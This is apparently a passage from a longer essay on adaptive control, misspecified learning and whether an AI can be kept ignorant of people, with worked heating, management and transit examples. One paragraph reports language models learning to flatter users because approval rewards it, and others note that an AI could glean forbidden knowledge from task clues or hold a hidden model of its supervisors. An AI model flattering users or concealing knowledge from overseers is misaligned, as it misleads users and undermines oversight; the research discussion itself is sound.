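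The modern controller has a proof of stability and a form of projection that puts a firm limit on its adaptive parameters. It also uses far more knowledge. Its designers calculated a good fixed controller for each of ten points along the planned flight and let adaptation correct only the differences. They built in how far the control surfaces could move, so that the controller would not treat a surface at its limit as an error in its parameters. It also measures more of the aircraft's motion and accounts for how rolling, pitching and turning affect each other.

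Dydek and colleagues conclude that with modern controllers all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely. Their simulation doesn't support so broad a claim, because it tests one assumed failure and did not reproduce the pilot's recovery from the spin. The controller was only part of what went wrong. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, use reconstructed flight data and emphasise failures of electrical power and instruments, which affected the pilot's decisions as well as the aircraft. They also blame design oversights in how the cockpit presented information. The crash shows that an adaptive controller can make a bad situation impossible to recover from, but it is weak evidence that adaptation caused the situation.

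### Repeating the counterexample in flight

To test whether newer methods had solved the problem, Dobrokhodov and colleagues recreated the Rohrs counterexample on a real aircraft. They added an adaptive controller to a small unmanned plane to adjust the turn-rate commands sent to its commercial autopilot. Software inserted a lag between the aircraft and the controller, so the aircraft's response at 1.6 rad/s arrived half a cycle late, as the motor's did at 16.1 rad/s.

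The conventional adaptive controller failed as predicted. Its parameters drifted until it commanded turns of more than 100 degrees per second, and only the autopilot's built-in limits protected the plane. The parameters slowly diverged even in flights without the artificial lag. With the e-modification, the parameters stayed bounded, but the plane no longer followed even the constant part of its target.

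The method tested, L1 adaptive control, treats all of the model's errors as one unknown signal, which it estimates 100 times a second. A filter removes changes much faster than 0.6 rad/s before the estimate reaches the autopilot, so the controller learns quickly but acts slowly on what it has learned. Engineers choose the filter in advance and check it with a small-gain-type condition, which limits how strongly the unmodelled effects may depend on the aircraft's motion. Projection also keeps the estimate within fixed bounds.

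With L1 control, the aircraft stayed stable at 1.6 rad/s. It followed the constant part of the target but could not follow such fast changes. At 0.3 rad/s, it followed both. In another test, the researchers let the conventional controller go unstable in flight and then switched to L1, which stabilized the aircraft in about 1.5 seconds.

The same team simulated a jammed aileron, one of the surfaces that make a plane roll. The autopilot alone regained control in about 20 seconds. Adding the conventional adaptive controller was worse than using no adaptation in this simulation, because recovery was no faster and the aircraft became unstable when the aileron came free again. With the e-modification, the aircraft took 35 seconds to recover from the jam and 50 seconds to readjust afterwards. With L1 control, it took 15 seconds each time.

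These are good results for L1 control, though its developers were on the team and the tests covered only a few kinds of error. The team also included Lena Valavani, who had worked on the original counterexample. *L1 Adaptive Control Law in support of Large Flight Envelope Modeling Work*, by Gregory, Xargay and colleagues, later described a flight test at NASA on a small-scale model of an airliner. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) combined L1 control with a model of the aircraft that the software learned during the flight. But Souanef (2022) warns that an L1 controller may perform badly or even become unstable if a fault or disturbance is too large.

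Any controller that changes while it runs is also hard to certify. In *L1 Adaptive Flight Control System*, Xargay, Hovakimyan and colleagues describe certification as a major challenge for current verification methods and say that suitable tools for analysing such nonlinear systems are missing. A simulation by Dobrokhodov and colleagues shows why ordinary testing is not enough. They gave the aircraft a flexible body that bends at 10 rad/s and added a disturbance at the same frequency. The conventional adaptive controller shook for 10 seconds, then settled down and followed its target as well as before. They removed the disturbance, waited 20 seconds and repeated it exactly. This time the parameters began to drift at once, and the aircraft became unstable.

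## Freezing one part while the rest keeps learning

A designer could freeze an AI's model of people and let the AI keep learning about everything else. This is less cautious than it sounds, because the result behaves more like an adaptive controller than a fixed one. The parts that still learn are adjusted to fit everything the AI observes, including the effects of the frozen part's errors. The motor's adaptive controller had the same problem with the lag that its model left out. With a partly frozen AI, the designer creates the gap in the model deliberately and forbids the AI to fill it.

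### Error absorption

An invented example shows what happens. An AI has to make an office building 1 degree warmer. Each unit of extra heating, u, would add 1 degree if the windows stayed shut, but the staff open them and let out 0.8 of it. The warming, y, is therefore

y = u − 0.8u = 0.2u

The AI is not allowed to model people, so it looks for the best rule of the form y = bu. It finds that b is 0.2 and sets u to 5, which produces exactly 1 degree. Then building work starts outside, the staff keep the windows shut, and the offices become 5 degrees warmer. A fully fixed AI that assumes y = u would have set u to 1 and left it there.

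| AI | Heating, u | Warming while staff open windows | Warming when they stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully fixed, assumes y = u | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Learns, but may not model people | 5 | 1 | 5 at first |

The learned number b has absorbed the error in the frozen part. More generally, suppose that y = βu + z, where β is the real strength of the heating and z is the effect of what people do. An AI that fits a straight line to u and y will find

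b = β + Cov(u, z)/Var(u)

The second term measures how much people's behaviour varies with the heating. If the staff open windows for reasons unrelated to the heating, the term is zero and b is correct. If they react to the heating, b is wrong, and more data only makes the AI more confident in the wrong value.

The learning AI does its job much better than the fixed one, but it is more vulnerable to changes in people's behaviour. If people cancel half of what it does, it doubles its effort. If they cancel 95 per cent, it multiplies its effort by 20, so when they stop, its effect is 20 times what was intended.

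Supervision can produce the same pattern. If managers cut every budget request from an AI by 80 per cent, the AI will learn to ask for five times what it needs, even if it has no concept of a manager. If a new manager then approves a request in full, the AI will get five times the budget it needs.

How long the overshoot lasts depends on how fast the AI learns. Suppose it moves b a tenth of the way towards the latest ratio of y to u each day. The offices are 5 degrees warmer on the first day with shut windows, 3.6 on the next, 1.9 after five days and 1.4 after ten. Faster learning would shorten the overshoot but could not prevent it on the first day, because the AI has no evidence of the change until it has overheated the building.

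If discomfort grows with the square of the error, the whole episode causes as much discomfort as 50 days in the fixed AI's chilly offices. The learning AI is therefore the better choice if the staff rarely change their habits. Comparing averages doesn't help if a single day at 5 degrees does permanent damage.

An AI with a good model of the staff would also have to set u to 5 while the windows were open. But it would know that four of the five units were going out of the windows, and it could cut the heating in advance if it saw that the staff were about to leave for a holiday. An ordinary thermostat that raises the heat until the room reaches its target would also end up at 5, without learning anything. Learning adds a further risk because the AI uses the wrong value of b it has learned in its other plans. It might conclude that the boiler delivers a fifth of its rated power and order a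 larger boiler.

The learning AI can even get the direction wrong. In the earlier example, the staff let out 3 degrees for every 2 that the heating added, so a fixed controller could make a cold room steadily colder. A learning AI would find that y = −0.5u and turn the heating down to make the room warmer. This works until the staff go home. Less heating then makes the building colder, and until the AI revises its estimate, it responds to the cold by turning the heating down again.

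### When learning makes a wrong belief more expensive

While the staff keep opening the windows, the heating AI has a wrong belief but takes the right action. Economists have studied when a wrong belief also leads to a wrong action. In *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018) analyse a person who is certain that he is more able than he really is. He never revises this belief, but he learns about something else from his results. His belief about himself corresponds to the frozen part of an AI's model.

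In their simplest version, the average output is

Q = a + φ − L(e − φ)

Here a is the person's ability, φ is the quality he is trying to learn about, and e is his action, which should match φ. L is the loss when it does not.

In an example with invented numbers, a manager must decide how much freedom to give a colleague. She overrates her own ability by 1 point, and each point of mismatch between the colleague's freedom and his ability lowers output by 0.8 points. If company rules fix his freedom at the right level, output is 1 point below what she expects. She concludes that he is 0.56 points less able than he is. In her view, this explains the whole shortfall, because she now also believes that the rules give him too much freedom, which would lower output by the other 0.44 points.

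If she can choose how much freedom he has, she gives him less. This lowers output, which she takes as further evidence against him. If she watches the results for a long time after each change, her error about him grows from 0.56 points to 1.05, then to 1.49, and finally approaches 5. By then, output is 4 points lower than with the right choice, but it matches what she expects given her low opinion of him.

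The loss in this example is four times as large as the original misjudgement, and it has no general upper limit. If each point of mismatch reduced output by 0.9 points instead of 0.8, she would end up 10 points wrong and lose 9 points of output. Heidhues and colleagues prove that, in general, the more the right action matters, the further the person ends up from it. Similar pessimism can make a person abandon a task that was worth continuing.

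A person who underrates himself does much less harm. If the manager underrated herself by 1 point, she would overrate the colleague by 0.56 points and give him slightly too much freedom. The resulting small loss would be evidence against her high opinion of him, which would limit her overestimate. With this formula for output, the loss from underconfidence is always smaller than the underconfidence itself. So if an AI's designer has to freeze a model that might be wrong, one that expects too little of people may be safer than one that expects too much.

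Learning does not always backfire in this way. Heidhues and colleagues assume that output rises with both ability and φ, and that the best action rises with φ. Their main condition is that the best action falls as ability rises, or does not depend on ability. With some further limits on how sharply output can change, they prove that the person's beliefs settle at the wrong value with probability 1. They mostly assume that he maximises the current period's output, but *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) finds that more overconfidence leads to less effort in a version where he plans ahead.

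An office could meet the main condition if the thermometer hangs by the windows and the desks stand by the radiators. When the staff get too hot, they open the windows, and the thermometer shows a cold room. An AI with a frozen model in which people never touch windows will attribute the cold to leaky walls. It will turn up the heating to compensate, even though the staff need less heat. The staff then open the windows wider, and the walls seem to leak even more.

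By contrast, the wrong belief is harmless if the two unknowns affect the result only through one combined quantity. A manager who cares only about a team's total ability will get the total right even if she credits too much of it to herself. In the example with y = 0.2u, the strength of the heating and the reaction of the staff combine into the single number b, so the AI chooses the right setting. But this assumes that neither unknown changes. When the staff stop opening the windows, b changes and the AI has to relearn it.

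### Why the learner does not notice

The overconfident person has no obvious reason to doubt himself. Heidhues and colleagues prove that once his beliefs and actions have settled, the differences between his predictions and his results look exactly like the random noise he expects, however much data he has. This happens because he no longer varies his actions. If someone made the manager alternate between two levels of freedom, her predictions would be wrong on average for at least one of them.

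Designers could test a partly frozen AI in the same way, by varying its actions on a fixed schedule and checking its predictions. This resembles the test signals that engineers add to give an adaptive controller informative data. This test would catch the manager's kind of error but not the heating AI's, since y = 0.2u is correct for every setting until people change their behaviour.

*Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) finds that overconfidence is more stable than underconfidence even when a person is willing to switch to a different model of the world. Overconfidence, the more harmful of the two errors, is therefore also harder to correct.

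Laboratory experiments with people support the theory. In *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?* (2020), people who overestimated their ability drew wrong conclusions about the other factor. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports that biased people's beliefs became increasingly mistaken, and that letting them experiment and gather new information was sometimes counterproductive. These results suggest that an AI's continued learning may not make up for a frozen error, although people may hold on to flattering beliefs for reasons that do not apply to an AI.

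### Berk-Nash equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a general account of where such learning can end. They consider agents that can represent only certain models of the world, none of which may be right. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, an agent takes the actions that are best according to its beliefs, and it believes only those models that best fit the results of these same actions. For a single agent, the best models are the ones that minimise

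K(σ, θ) = Σₓ σ(x) E[ln(Q(y|x)/Q_θ(y|x))]

Here σ(x) is how often the agent takes action x, Q(y|x) is the real probability of result y, and Q_θ(y|x) is the probability according to model θ. The logarithm measures how badly the model fits. Actions that the agent never takes have no weight, so a model can be completely wrong about them without this worsening its measured fit.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that at least one such equilibrium always exists when there are finitely many possible actions and results and the set of models meets some technical conditions. If an agent's behaviour settles down, it settles at one of these equilibria. But it may never settle, as in their example of a seller who can charge 2 or 10 for a product. At the low price the seller sells 34 units and earns 68, and at the high price it sells 2 units and earns 20. However, the seller can only represent demand that falls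 less steeply with price than real demand does. After a long run at the low price, the best model it can represent predicts sales of 10 units at the high price, for earnings of 100. The seller raises the price and sells only 2 units. After a long run at the high price, the low price looks better again. In equilibrium, the seller mixes the two prices and charges the high one 1 time in 36.

In another example of error absorption, an instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises him, and watches him perform again. Each performance is pure chance, so the student tends to do better after a bad performance and worse after a good one. The instructor's model leaves this out. If she criticises every below-average performance and praises the rest, the next performance will be 0.8 standard deviations better on average after criticism and 0.8 worse after praise. She attributes both changes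 to her words and starts to criticise some good performances too. If she does not mind being unfair, she ends up criticising every performance. An AI tutor could make the same mistake if it learned the effects of its messages while its belief that students do not change by themselves stayed frozen.

Sometimes the learned part of a model can fully make up for what the model leaves out. In Esponda and Pouzo's example of monetary policy, unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than the public expected, but the government believes that inflation itself reduces unemployment. Its model still fits the data perfectly, because the constant in its equation absorbs the public's expectations. It ends up choosing the same policy as a government that understands expectations but takes them as given. But that policy is not very good. If normal unemployment is 6 per cent and each point of surprise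 inflation lowers it by half a point, the government chooses 3 per cent inflation. The public expects this, so unemployment stays at 6 per cent. A government that understood expectations and could commit to a policy in advance would choose zero inflation and have the same unemployment.

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply this theory to language models. They argue that a model that cannot distinguish a user's approval from a correct answer will flatter the user, receive approval, and treat that approval as evidence that flattery works. They report that six model families behaved as the theory predicts, acting safely only in a narrow range of reward settings. These tests measured behaviour, so they do not establish that the models hold the beliefs the theory describes.

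Their remedy is to design what an AI is able to believe, so that no belief it can hold would justify an unsafe action. This is close to exclusion but demands more of the designer, who has to remove dangerous beliefs and also work out which of the remaining beliefs the AI will end up with. What the instructor's model leaves out is enough to make her harsh, even though the model contains nothing dangerous.

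### A fixed model that limits a learned one

Control engineers have an arrangement in which a fixed model and a learned one work together safely, under stated assumptions. Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011), in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, start from a common method called model predictive control. The controller uses a model to plan several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, measures the result and plans again. Their version keeps two models of the same system:

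Fixed model: next x = Ax + Bu + d, where d can be anything in a set W

Learned model: next x = Ax + Bu + O(x, u)

Here x is the system's state, u is the controller's action, and A and B are fixed matrices. The set W is an explicit limit on the fixed model's error. O is a correction that the controller can learn from data with any statistical method, including a neural network.

The controller uses the learned model to find the plan with the best predicted result, but it considers only plans that the fixed model shows to be safe for every error in W. The learned model can therefore improve or worsen the controller's performance, but it cannot make an unsafe plan acceptable.

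When the controller checks a plan, it leaves a margin for accumulated errors. Suppose a room must stay between 18 and 24 degrees. The fixed model may be wrong by up to 1 degree per step, and a simple feedback rule halves any deviation from the plan at each step. The real temperature can then differ from the planned one by 1 degree after one step, 1.5 after two and 1.75 after three, but never by more than 2. The planned temperature must therefore stay between 19 and 23 degrees at the first step and between 19.5 and 22.5 at the second, with the range narrowing toward 20 to 22 at later steps.

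The plan must also end in a set of states from which a simple backup controller can keep the system within its limits forever, for any errors in W. This leads to the main theorem, which is that a controller that starts with a safe plan will have one at every later step and so stay safe, because it can always continue the previous plan and let the backup controller add one step at the end.

The proof holds for any learned correction, but it needs four assumptions:

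- The error of the fixed model is always inside W, for every allowed state and action.
- The controller can measure the whole state, with at most a bounded measurement error.
- The engineers can compute a suitable set of final states. If W is too large, no such set exists.
- The system starts in a state from which a safe plan exists.

Aswani and colleagues considered using the learned model to loosen the safety limits as the model improved, but decided against it because the model might be wrong. The controller therefore stays cautious even after it has learned a great deal. If the data are varied enough and the correction has the right form, the controller's actions approach those of a controller that knows the real system and plans under the same limits. Aswani and colleagues leave open how to guarantee that variety.

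### Tests and successors

In one test, the controller ran the heating and cooling of a single room in Berkeley. It used up to 30 per cent less energy than the room's existing thermostat control on warm days and up to 70 per cent less on cooler days. In a seven-floor university building, it saved an average of 1.5 megawatt-hours a day. These comparisons do not separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of planning ahead, since the old controls did neither.

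Researchers tested safety more directly on a small four-rotor helicopter. They deliberately made the learning unstable so that it would learn the wrong things, and the safety limits still kept the helicopter from crashing into the ground. With learning working normally, the helicopter could catch ping-pong balls thrown to it. In a simulation of a jet engine's compressor, the controller did as well as one with an accurate nonlinear model, but it took 0.9 seconds to compute each step, while the other took 0.4.

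A later paper, *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018), separates the safety check from the learning even further. Its method lets any learning controller propose an action, then uses a conservative model to check whether a safe plan could follow it. If not, the method changes the action as little as necessary.

*Planning to Learn* (Srinivasan, Panse and Chou, 2026) presents a controller that uses learning to relax its safety margins, but only by as much as it can guarantee. The controller starts with known limits on an unknown quantity, such as the wind. For each possible plan, it calculates how much measurements are guaranteed to narrow those limits. In simulations of a car, this reduced the region the car might enter to between 18 and 53 per cent of its size without learning. The method also controlled a simulated four-legged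 robot with 61 state variables while learning eight unknown properties of its joints, and it stabilised a real drone.

One of their comparisons tests a controller that treats a known source of error as zero. The planner approximates the car's curved motion with straight lines and normally adds a margin for the resulting error. In the harder of two versions of the problem, removing the margin made the predicted region about a fifth as large, so the plan appeared much more precise. But under the worst disturbances, the real car was outside that region 2.2 per cent of the time, whereas it never left the region predicted with the margin.

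### Zero error and bounded error

A designer who freezes an AI's model of people without allowing for its errors does something similar. In learning-based model predictive control, this means the error set W contains only zero, so the controller leaves no margin and the theorem stops applying as soon as people do anything the model did not predict. The frozen model also influences what the rest of the system learns and which plans look best. Aswani and colleagues, by contrast, use their fixed model to rule out actions, which requires only a limit on its error.

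In the heating example, suppose the offices must never warm by more than 1.5 degrees, and the designer knows only that the staff let out between 0 and 80 per cent of the heat. The AI may then set u no higher than 1.5. While the staff open the windows, the offices warm by only 0.3 degrees, compared with 0.2 for the fully fixed AI and 1 for the unguarded learner. The 1.5-degree guarantee gives up most of what learning had gained, because the AI must always allow for the staff to stop opening the windows. With a limit of 3 degrees, it could reach 0.6. Projection, which limits an adaptive controller's parameters, involves a similar sacrifice.

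This kind of guard is compatible with keeping the AI ignorant of people, because an AI that read the 80 per cent limit would learn almost nothing about how to manipulate anyone. But the designer still has to study people to find the limit, as with a fixed controller. Srinivasan and colleagues assume known limits on quantities such as wind and friction, which engineers can measure beforehand and which stay the same when a controller starts to rely on them.

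The guard does not keep the AI ignorant either. In the Berkeley room, the learned correction estimated the combined heat from people, equipment and sunshine using only the thermostat's temperature readings. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested a drone planner with a reward for gaining information, and it chose a higher route where it could measure the wind more accurately. The drone ended up 1.2 centimetres from its goal on average, compared with 3.4 without the reward. An AI with such a reward would have a reason to provoke informative reactions from the people around it, so a designer who wanted to keep it ignorant would also have to give up the accuracy gained from the reward.

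## What an agent cannot do without the missing knowledge

The argument for keeping an AI ignorant depends on the AI still being able to do its job. Examples like the heating AI cannot settle whether it can, because a cleverer design might avoid the problem. A theorem can settle the question for every design that meets its assumptions.

### The internal model principle

With K = 9, the thermostat in the earlier example holds the house at 18°C instead of 20°C. Engineers remove such errors with integral action, which adds up the error over time:

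du/dt = k(r − y)

The heater setting, u, rises as long as the house is too cold and stops changing only when the temperature, y, equals the target, r. When it is 0°C outside, u settles at 20. If the radiators give 10 per cent less heat than expected, u settles at 22.2 and the house still reaches the target of 20°C.

Constant cold weather obeys the equation dw/dt = 0, where w is the disturbance. Once the error is zero, the controller obeys the same equation, du/dt = 0, so it contains a small copy of the process that generates the disturbance. Francis and Wonham proved in the mid-1970s that, in linear systems, a controller that cancels a persistent disturbance completely, and still does so when the plant changes slightly, must use feedback from the error and contain such a copy. This is their internal model principle, and Wonham (2018) asserts it for a much wider class of systems, including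 nonlinear ones.

The requirement that the controller cope with small changes matters because, as *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* points out, a system whose output is zero whatever happens contains no copy of anything.

The copy a controller needs depends on the disturbance. Suppose the outdoor temperature swings by 5 degrees either way each day. In the one-hour house with k = 1 per hour, integral action still lets the indoor temperature swing by about 1.4 degrees either way. The controller needs an internal oscillator with a period of one day to remove the swing entirely.

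*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) stresses that the controller's copy is of the disturbance's source, not of the system it controls. This copy can be very simple. If the people in an office give off a steady amount of heat, an integral controller can cancel it exactly while storing a single number. But if they arrive at nine and leave at five, exact cancellation requires a stored copy of the whole day's pattern, which reveals when people come and go. A designer who wants to hide that schedule from the AI has to accept some error, though ordinary feedback can often keep it small.

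The principle does not cover people who react to the heating. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) explain that the source of the disturbance must run by itself, with no influence from the controller. They also find one of the standard assumptions hard to motivate. They describe the internal model as a very limited kind of belief, because it keeps predicting the disturbance without learning from what the controller observes.

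### A limit on what feedback can learn

A controller that does not know how people will react could try to find out as it goes along. Xie and Guo calculated how far this can work for a simple class of systems, which Guo, in *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, describes as follows:

next y = f(y) + u + w

Here y is the state, u is the controller's action, w is bounded noise, and f is a completely unknown function. The uncertainty, L, limits how steeply f can vary over long distances. For any two states x and x′,

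|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L|x − x′| + A

for some constant A. (Strictly, this only has to hold for every slope greater than L.)

A single learning controller can keep the state bounded for every such f if L is below 3/2 + √2, or about 2.91. At or above that value, every controller fails for some f. For example, suppose y is an office's temperature and f includes the staff's reactions. If a difference of 1 degree today can change tomorrow's temperature by up to 2 degrees, a learning controller can keep the temperature bounded. If the change can be as large as 3 degrees, no controller can do so for every possible f.

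The successful controller finds the earlier state most similar to the present one, predicts that f will take roughly the same value as it did there, and aims for the middle of the range of states visited so far. Let d be the distance to that earlier state and R half the width of the range. Leaving out the constants, the prediction can be wrong by up to Ld, so the next state may land up to Ld − R outside the range.

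With L = 3 and d = R = 1, the next state can land 2 outside. Now d and R are both 2, so the one after that can land 4 outside, and so on. Each mistake takes the system somewhere new, where its experience is less useful. More generally, d and R can both grow by a factor λ at every step if

L = λ + λ/(2(λ − 1))

For λ above 1, the right-hand side has a minimum of 3/2 + √2, which it reaches when λ is about 1.71. This kind of growth is therefore impossible when L is below 3/2 + √2.

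Learning raises the limit on L from 1 to 2.91, but only when there is a single variable. If L is less than 1, the state stays bounded without a controller. If L is 1 or more, a correction in fixed proportion to the state fails for some f, because the controller does not know in which direction f will push. *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems* (Liu, 2026) proves that the limit falls towards 1 as the number of interacting variables grows. It is at least 1.4 for two variables and less than 1.141 for 100. For 1,000 variables it is less than 1.020, so a controller that starts with no knowledge of f can guarantee almost nothing beyond what would have happened without it.

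How fast f can grow before learning fails depends on how much the designer already knows. Guo reports that if the designer knows the shape of f and only one multiplier is unknown, learning works even when f grows as fast as any power of y below the fourth. With many unknown multipliers, learning can fail at any power above the first.

How often the controller measures the state also matters. In a related continuous system where L is 1 per hour, a controller that measures the state every hour can keep it bounded, but no controller that measures it every eight hours can guarantee this.

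A designer who knows part of f can build that part into the controller, and L then measures only the uncertainty in the rest of f. If the model excludes people, their whole reaction remains part of that uncertainty. This does little harm if they hardly react, but it could make the system impossible to stabilise if many people react strongly and influence one another. These are worst-case results, so a controller may still succeed with a particular group even when L is above the limit.

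### Robust agents need causal models

An AI usually has to perform well, which is harder than keeping a temperature within bounds. Researchers call the difference between its results and the best possible ones regret. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent with low regret across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. Such a model predicts the effects of intervening in the environment, as well as which things usually occur together.

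One example in the paper is a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have received a different treatment. Adding invented numbers to this example shows how the proof works. Suppose everyone on the ward had a disease, a share q has received a treatment, and the treatment cures 80 per cent of those who get it. The doctor knows q but cannot tell the patients apart, so she must give them all the same label, high-risk or low-risk. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should choose high-risk as long as more than half are still ill. The share still ill is 1 − 0.8q, which falls to half when q reaches 62.5 per cent, so she should switch to low-risk at that point.

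An observer who sees her switch at 62.5 per cent can calculate the cure rate, since 0.5/0.625 is 80 per cent. If she believed that the treatment cured only 60 per cent of patients, she would switch at 83 per cent. On a ward where three quarters of the patients had received the treatment, she would then be wrong about 60 per cent of them instead of 40 per cent. She can decide well on every ward only if her decisions reflect the true cure rate.

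For an agent with no regret, the decisions reveal the exact causal model in almost all environments. With a small regret, the errors in the model grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing. The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The agent copes with changes to every relevant variable, including hidden ones, without retraining. It may know what has changed.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment.
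- The decision does not affect the environment that determines the score, as when a doctor only classifies patients.

Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem still holds without the last assumption, which a heating AI would violate.

The model needs to include only the causes of the agent's score. If people have no effect on the score, the agent doesn't need to know anything about them. In the office, the staff's habits do affect the temperature, and the heating AI overheated the building when the staff stopped opening the windows. If the theorem extends to this case, no design could have handled every such change well without a causal model of the staff, even with a warning that building work was about to start.

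An AI that only has to cope with changes in the weather and the boiler needs less causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt expect such an agent to have some, but they proved their result only for agents that cope with every kind of change.

### Agents that can pursue many long goals

A second theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), is about a variety of goals instead of changes in the environment. It concerns an agent that can follow long sequences of instructions. One example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine in several steps or find an engineer. To choose well, the robot has to know how likely each step is to succeed.

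Suppose an office worker opens the window on 80 per cent of warm afternoons. An observer offers the AI a choice between two goals for a hundred warm afternoons: the window opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. A competent AI will choose the second goal when k is 60 and the first when k is 95. The observer can vary k to find where the AI switches, and so estimate the 80 per cent from its choices alone.

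More formally, let n be the greatest number of steps in a goal. Suppose the agent's chance of achieving any such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the true probability of some transition is P, an observer can recover it from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With n = 101, δ = 10 per cent and P = 80 per cent, the error is at most 6 percentage points. Longer goals and better performance require a more accurate model.

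The agent must see the whole state of its environment, and the probabilities must not change over time. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other. An environment in which supervisors can permanently shut the agent down does not meet this last condition.

An agent can still be ignorant in two ways. If it cares only about the immediate result of its next action, it does not need to know the probabilities, only which action is best. It may also know little about rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.1 per cent, the formula allows an error of nearly 0.5 percentage points, almost five times the probability itself. A very capable AI could therefore have a poor idea of how often its supervisors intervene, if they rarely do.

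Later work removes some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only low average regret over a set of tasks. Nayebi also proves that to do well on tests that depend on a part of the environment it cannot see, an agent must remember whatever it needs to predict the results. So if the heating AI's tasks depend on how full the building is, withholding badge counts would not be enough, because a competent AI would still have to keep track of evidence about occupancy, such as how quickly the rooms warmed up that morning.

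*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that the earlier theorems assume the agent already knows its task or the domain it is in, which is a simplification.

### Competence away from the excluded part

Neither theorem rules out an AI that is ignorant of people and good at something else. In the window example, the observer learned about the worker by giving the AI goals that involved the window. An AI that never has to pursue such goals need not know about the worker. Nayebi points out more generally that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

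*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct challenge to the idea that capable agents must understand everything. It proves that any less-than-optimal agent of a standard type will almost always fail at some sufficiently long goal, so no such agent can be good at goals of every length. Small errors multiply, so if an agent is 1 per cent less likely than the best agent to succeed at each of 500 steps, its chance of completing them all is less than 1 per cent of the best agent's.

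They then prove a local version of the theorem, in which competence at goals that depend on one transition guarantees an accurate model of that transition only. In the window example, this lowers their bound on the error from 6 percentage points to 2.6. To test the idea, they trained agents on limited experience of a maze with 625 cells. An agent took a nearly optimal route to a key and a door placed where it had passed their test, but it wandered and often got stuck in loops when looking for a pen and paper placed where it had failed.

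The challenge weakens the claim that general agents must have a complete model of their environment, but it does not refute the original theorem, which applies to goals up to a fixed length. Richens and colleagues ran experiments in which agents failed completely at some goals. An observer could still recover a fairly accurate model from the agents' choices, as long as the agents performed well on average.

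A narrow agent may need very little knowledge. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that the best policy for maximising a single reward in an environment with n states and m actions contains n log m bits of information about the environment. For 1,000 states and 4 actions, this is 2,000 bits, whereas a full description of the environment takes about 4 million probabilities.

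A partial model can even be an advantage. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot arm planned tabletop tasks using a language model as its world model. The arm earned higher rewards when it considered only actions likely to achieve something, such as picking up a block with nothing on top, than when it used the full model. But in a block-stacking test, leaving out the wrong actions made the planner fail badly even with a perfect model of the world, so the omission helped only when the designers knew what was irrelevant.

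These results support exclusion for an AI whose tasks do not involve people. They also show that ignorance is hard to verify, because Lu and colleagues cannot tell whether an agent that fails at something lacks the knowledge or plans badly. An AI that seems very bad at predicting its supervisors may still have a good model of them.

### Finding useful work that does not involve people

An AI that knows nothing about people but is excellent at everything else still needs something useful to do. *Thoughts on Human Models*, which argues for this kind of AI, describes four difficulties.

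First, an AI that cannot model people cannot work out for itself what would be useful, because that information comes mostly from people. It might be able to prove theorems or build objects atom by atom, but either people or another system that does not model them would have to turn each useful project into tasks that make no reference to human wishes.

Tasks, even abstract puzzles, also reveal a little about the people who set them, especially if the task is a disguised version of a practical problem. This matters more for safety than for usefulness, since an AI might use such clues to learn what it is not supposed to know.

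The other two difficulties concern competition with AIs that do model people. Written specifications usually leave out something that people care about. An AI that understands its users can fill such gaps, but one that doesn't will do exactly what the specification says. Even with a perfect specification, modelling people may be the best way to do jobs where developers want the AI to reproduce some part of human thinking.

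These disadvantages matter for safety too, because the exclusion doesn't protect people who switch to an AI without it. Arbital is more hopeful about a few important projects, arguing that an AI that understood only material objects and technology could still change the world's situation. The developers of such an AI might not need to compete for ordinary customers. But the same restriction would block several obvious ways of teaching the AI what people want.

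### Where ignorance is cheap and where it is expensive

The theorems suggest asking whether people affect the score, whether they react to what the AI does, and whether the AI must cope when their behaviour changes.

| Task | How people affect the result | Likely cost of excluding them |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Not at all, if a program checks the proofs | Low |
| Designing faster transistors | Hardly, once someone has chosen what to measure | Low |
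| Heating an office | They give off heat and open windows | Low while their habits stay the same |
| Designing a transit network | They decide where and when to travel | High, unless planners supply forecasts |
| Acting as a personal assistant | They decide what counts as success | Very high |

Theorem proving is the clearest case for exclusion. A proof checker accepts or rejects each proof without relying on anyone's opinion, so human behaviour does not affect the score. The AI can also practise on computer-generated problems. Kumar and Garrabrant think an AI trained in a computer-generated world is much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Developers may also lose little by removing only a narrow subject from ordinary training text, as O'Brien and colleagues found with dual-use biology, but this leaves most knowledge of people in place.

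Transit design is harder because passengers respond to the network. Suppose planners tell the AI that 10,000 people a day travel from a suburb to the centre. The AI replaces a 40-minute bus journey with a 20-minute train journey and provides 10,000 seats. If every minute saved attracts another 250 passengers, 15,000 people turn up and a third of them have no seat. An AI that modelled how passengers respond to faster journeys might have foreseen the shortage.

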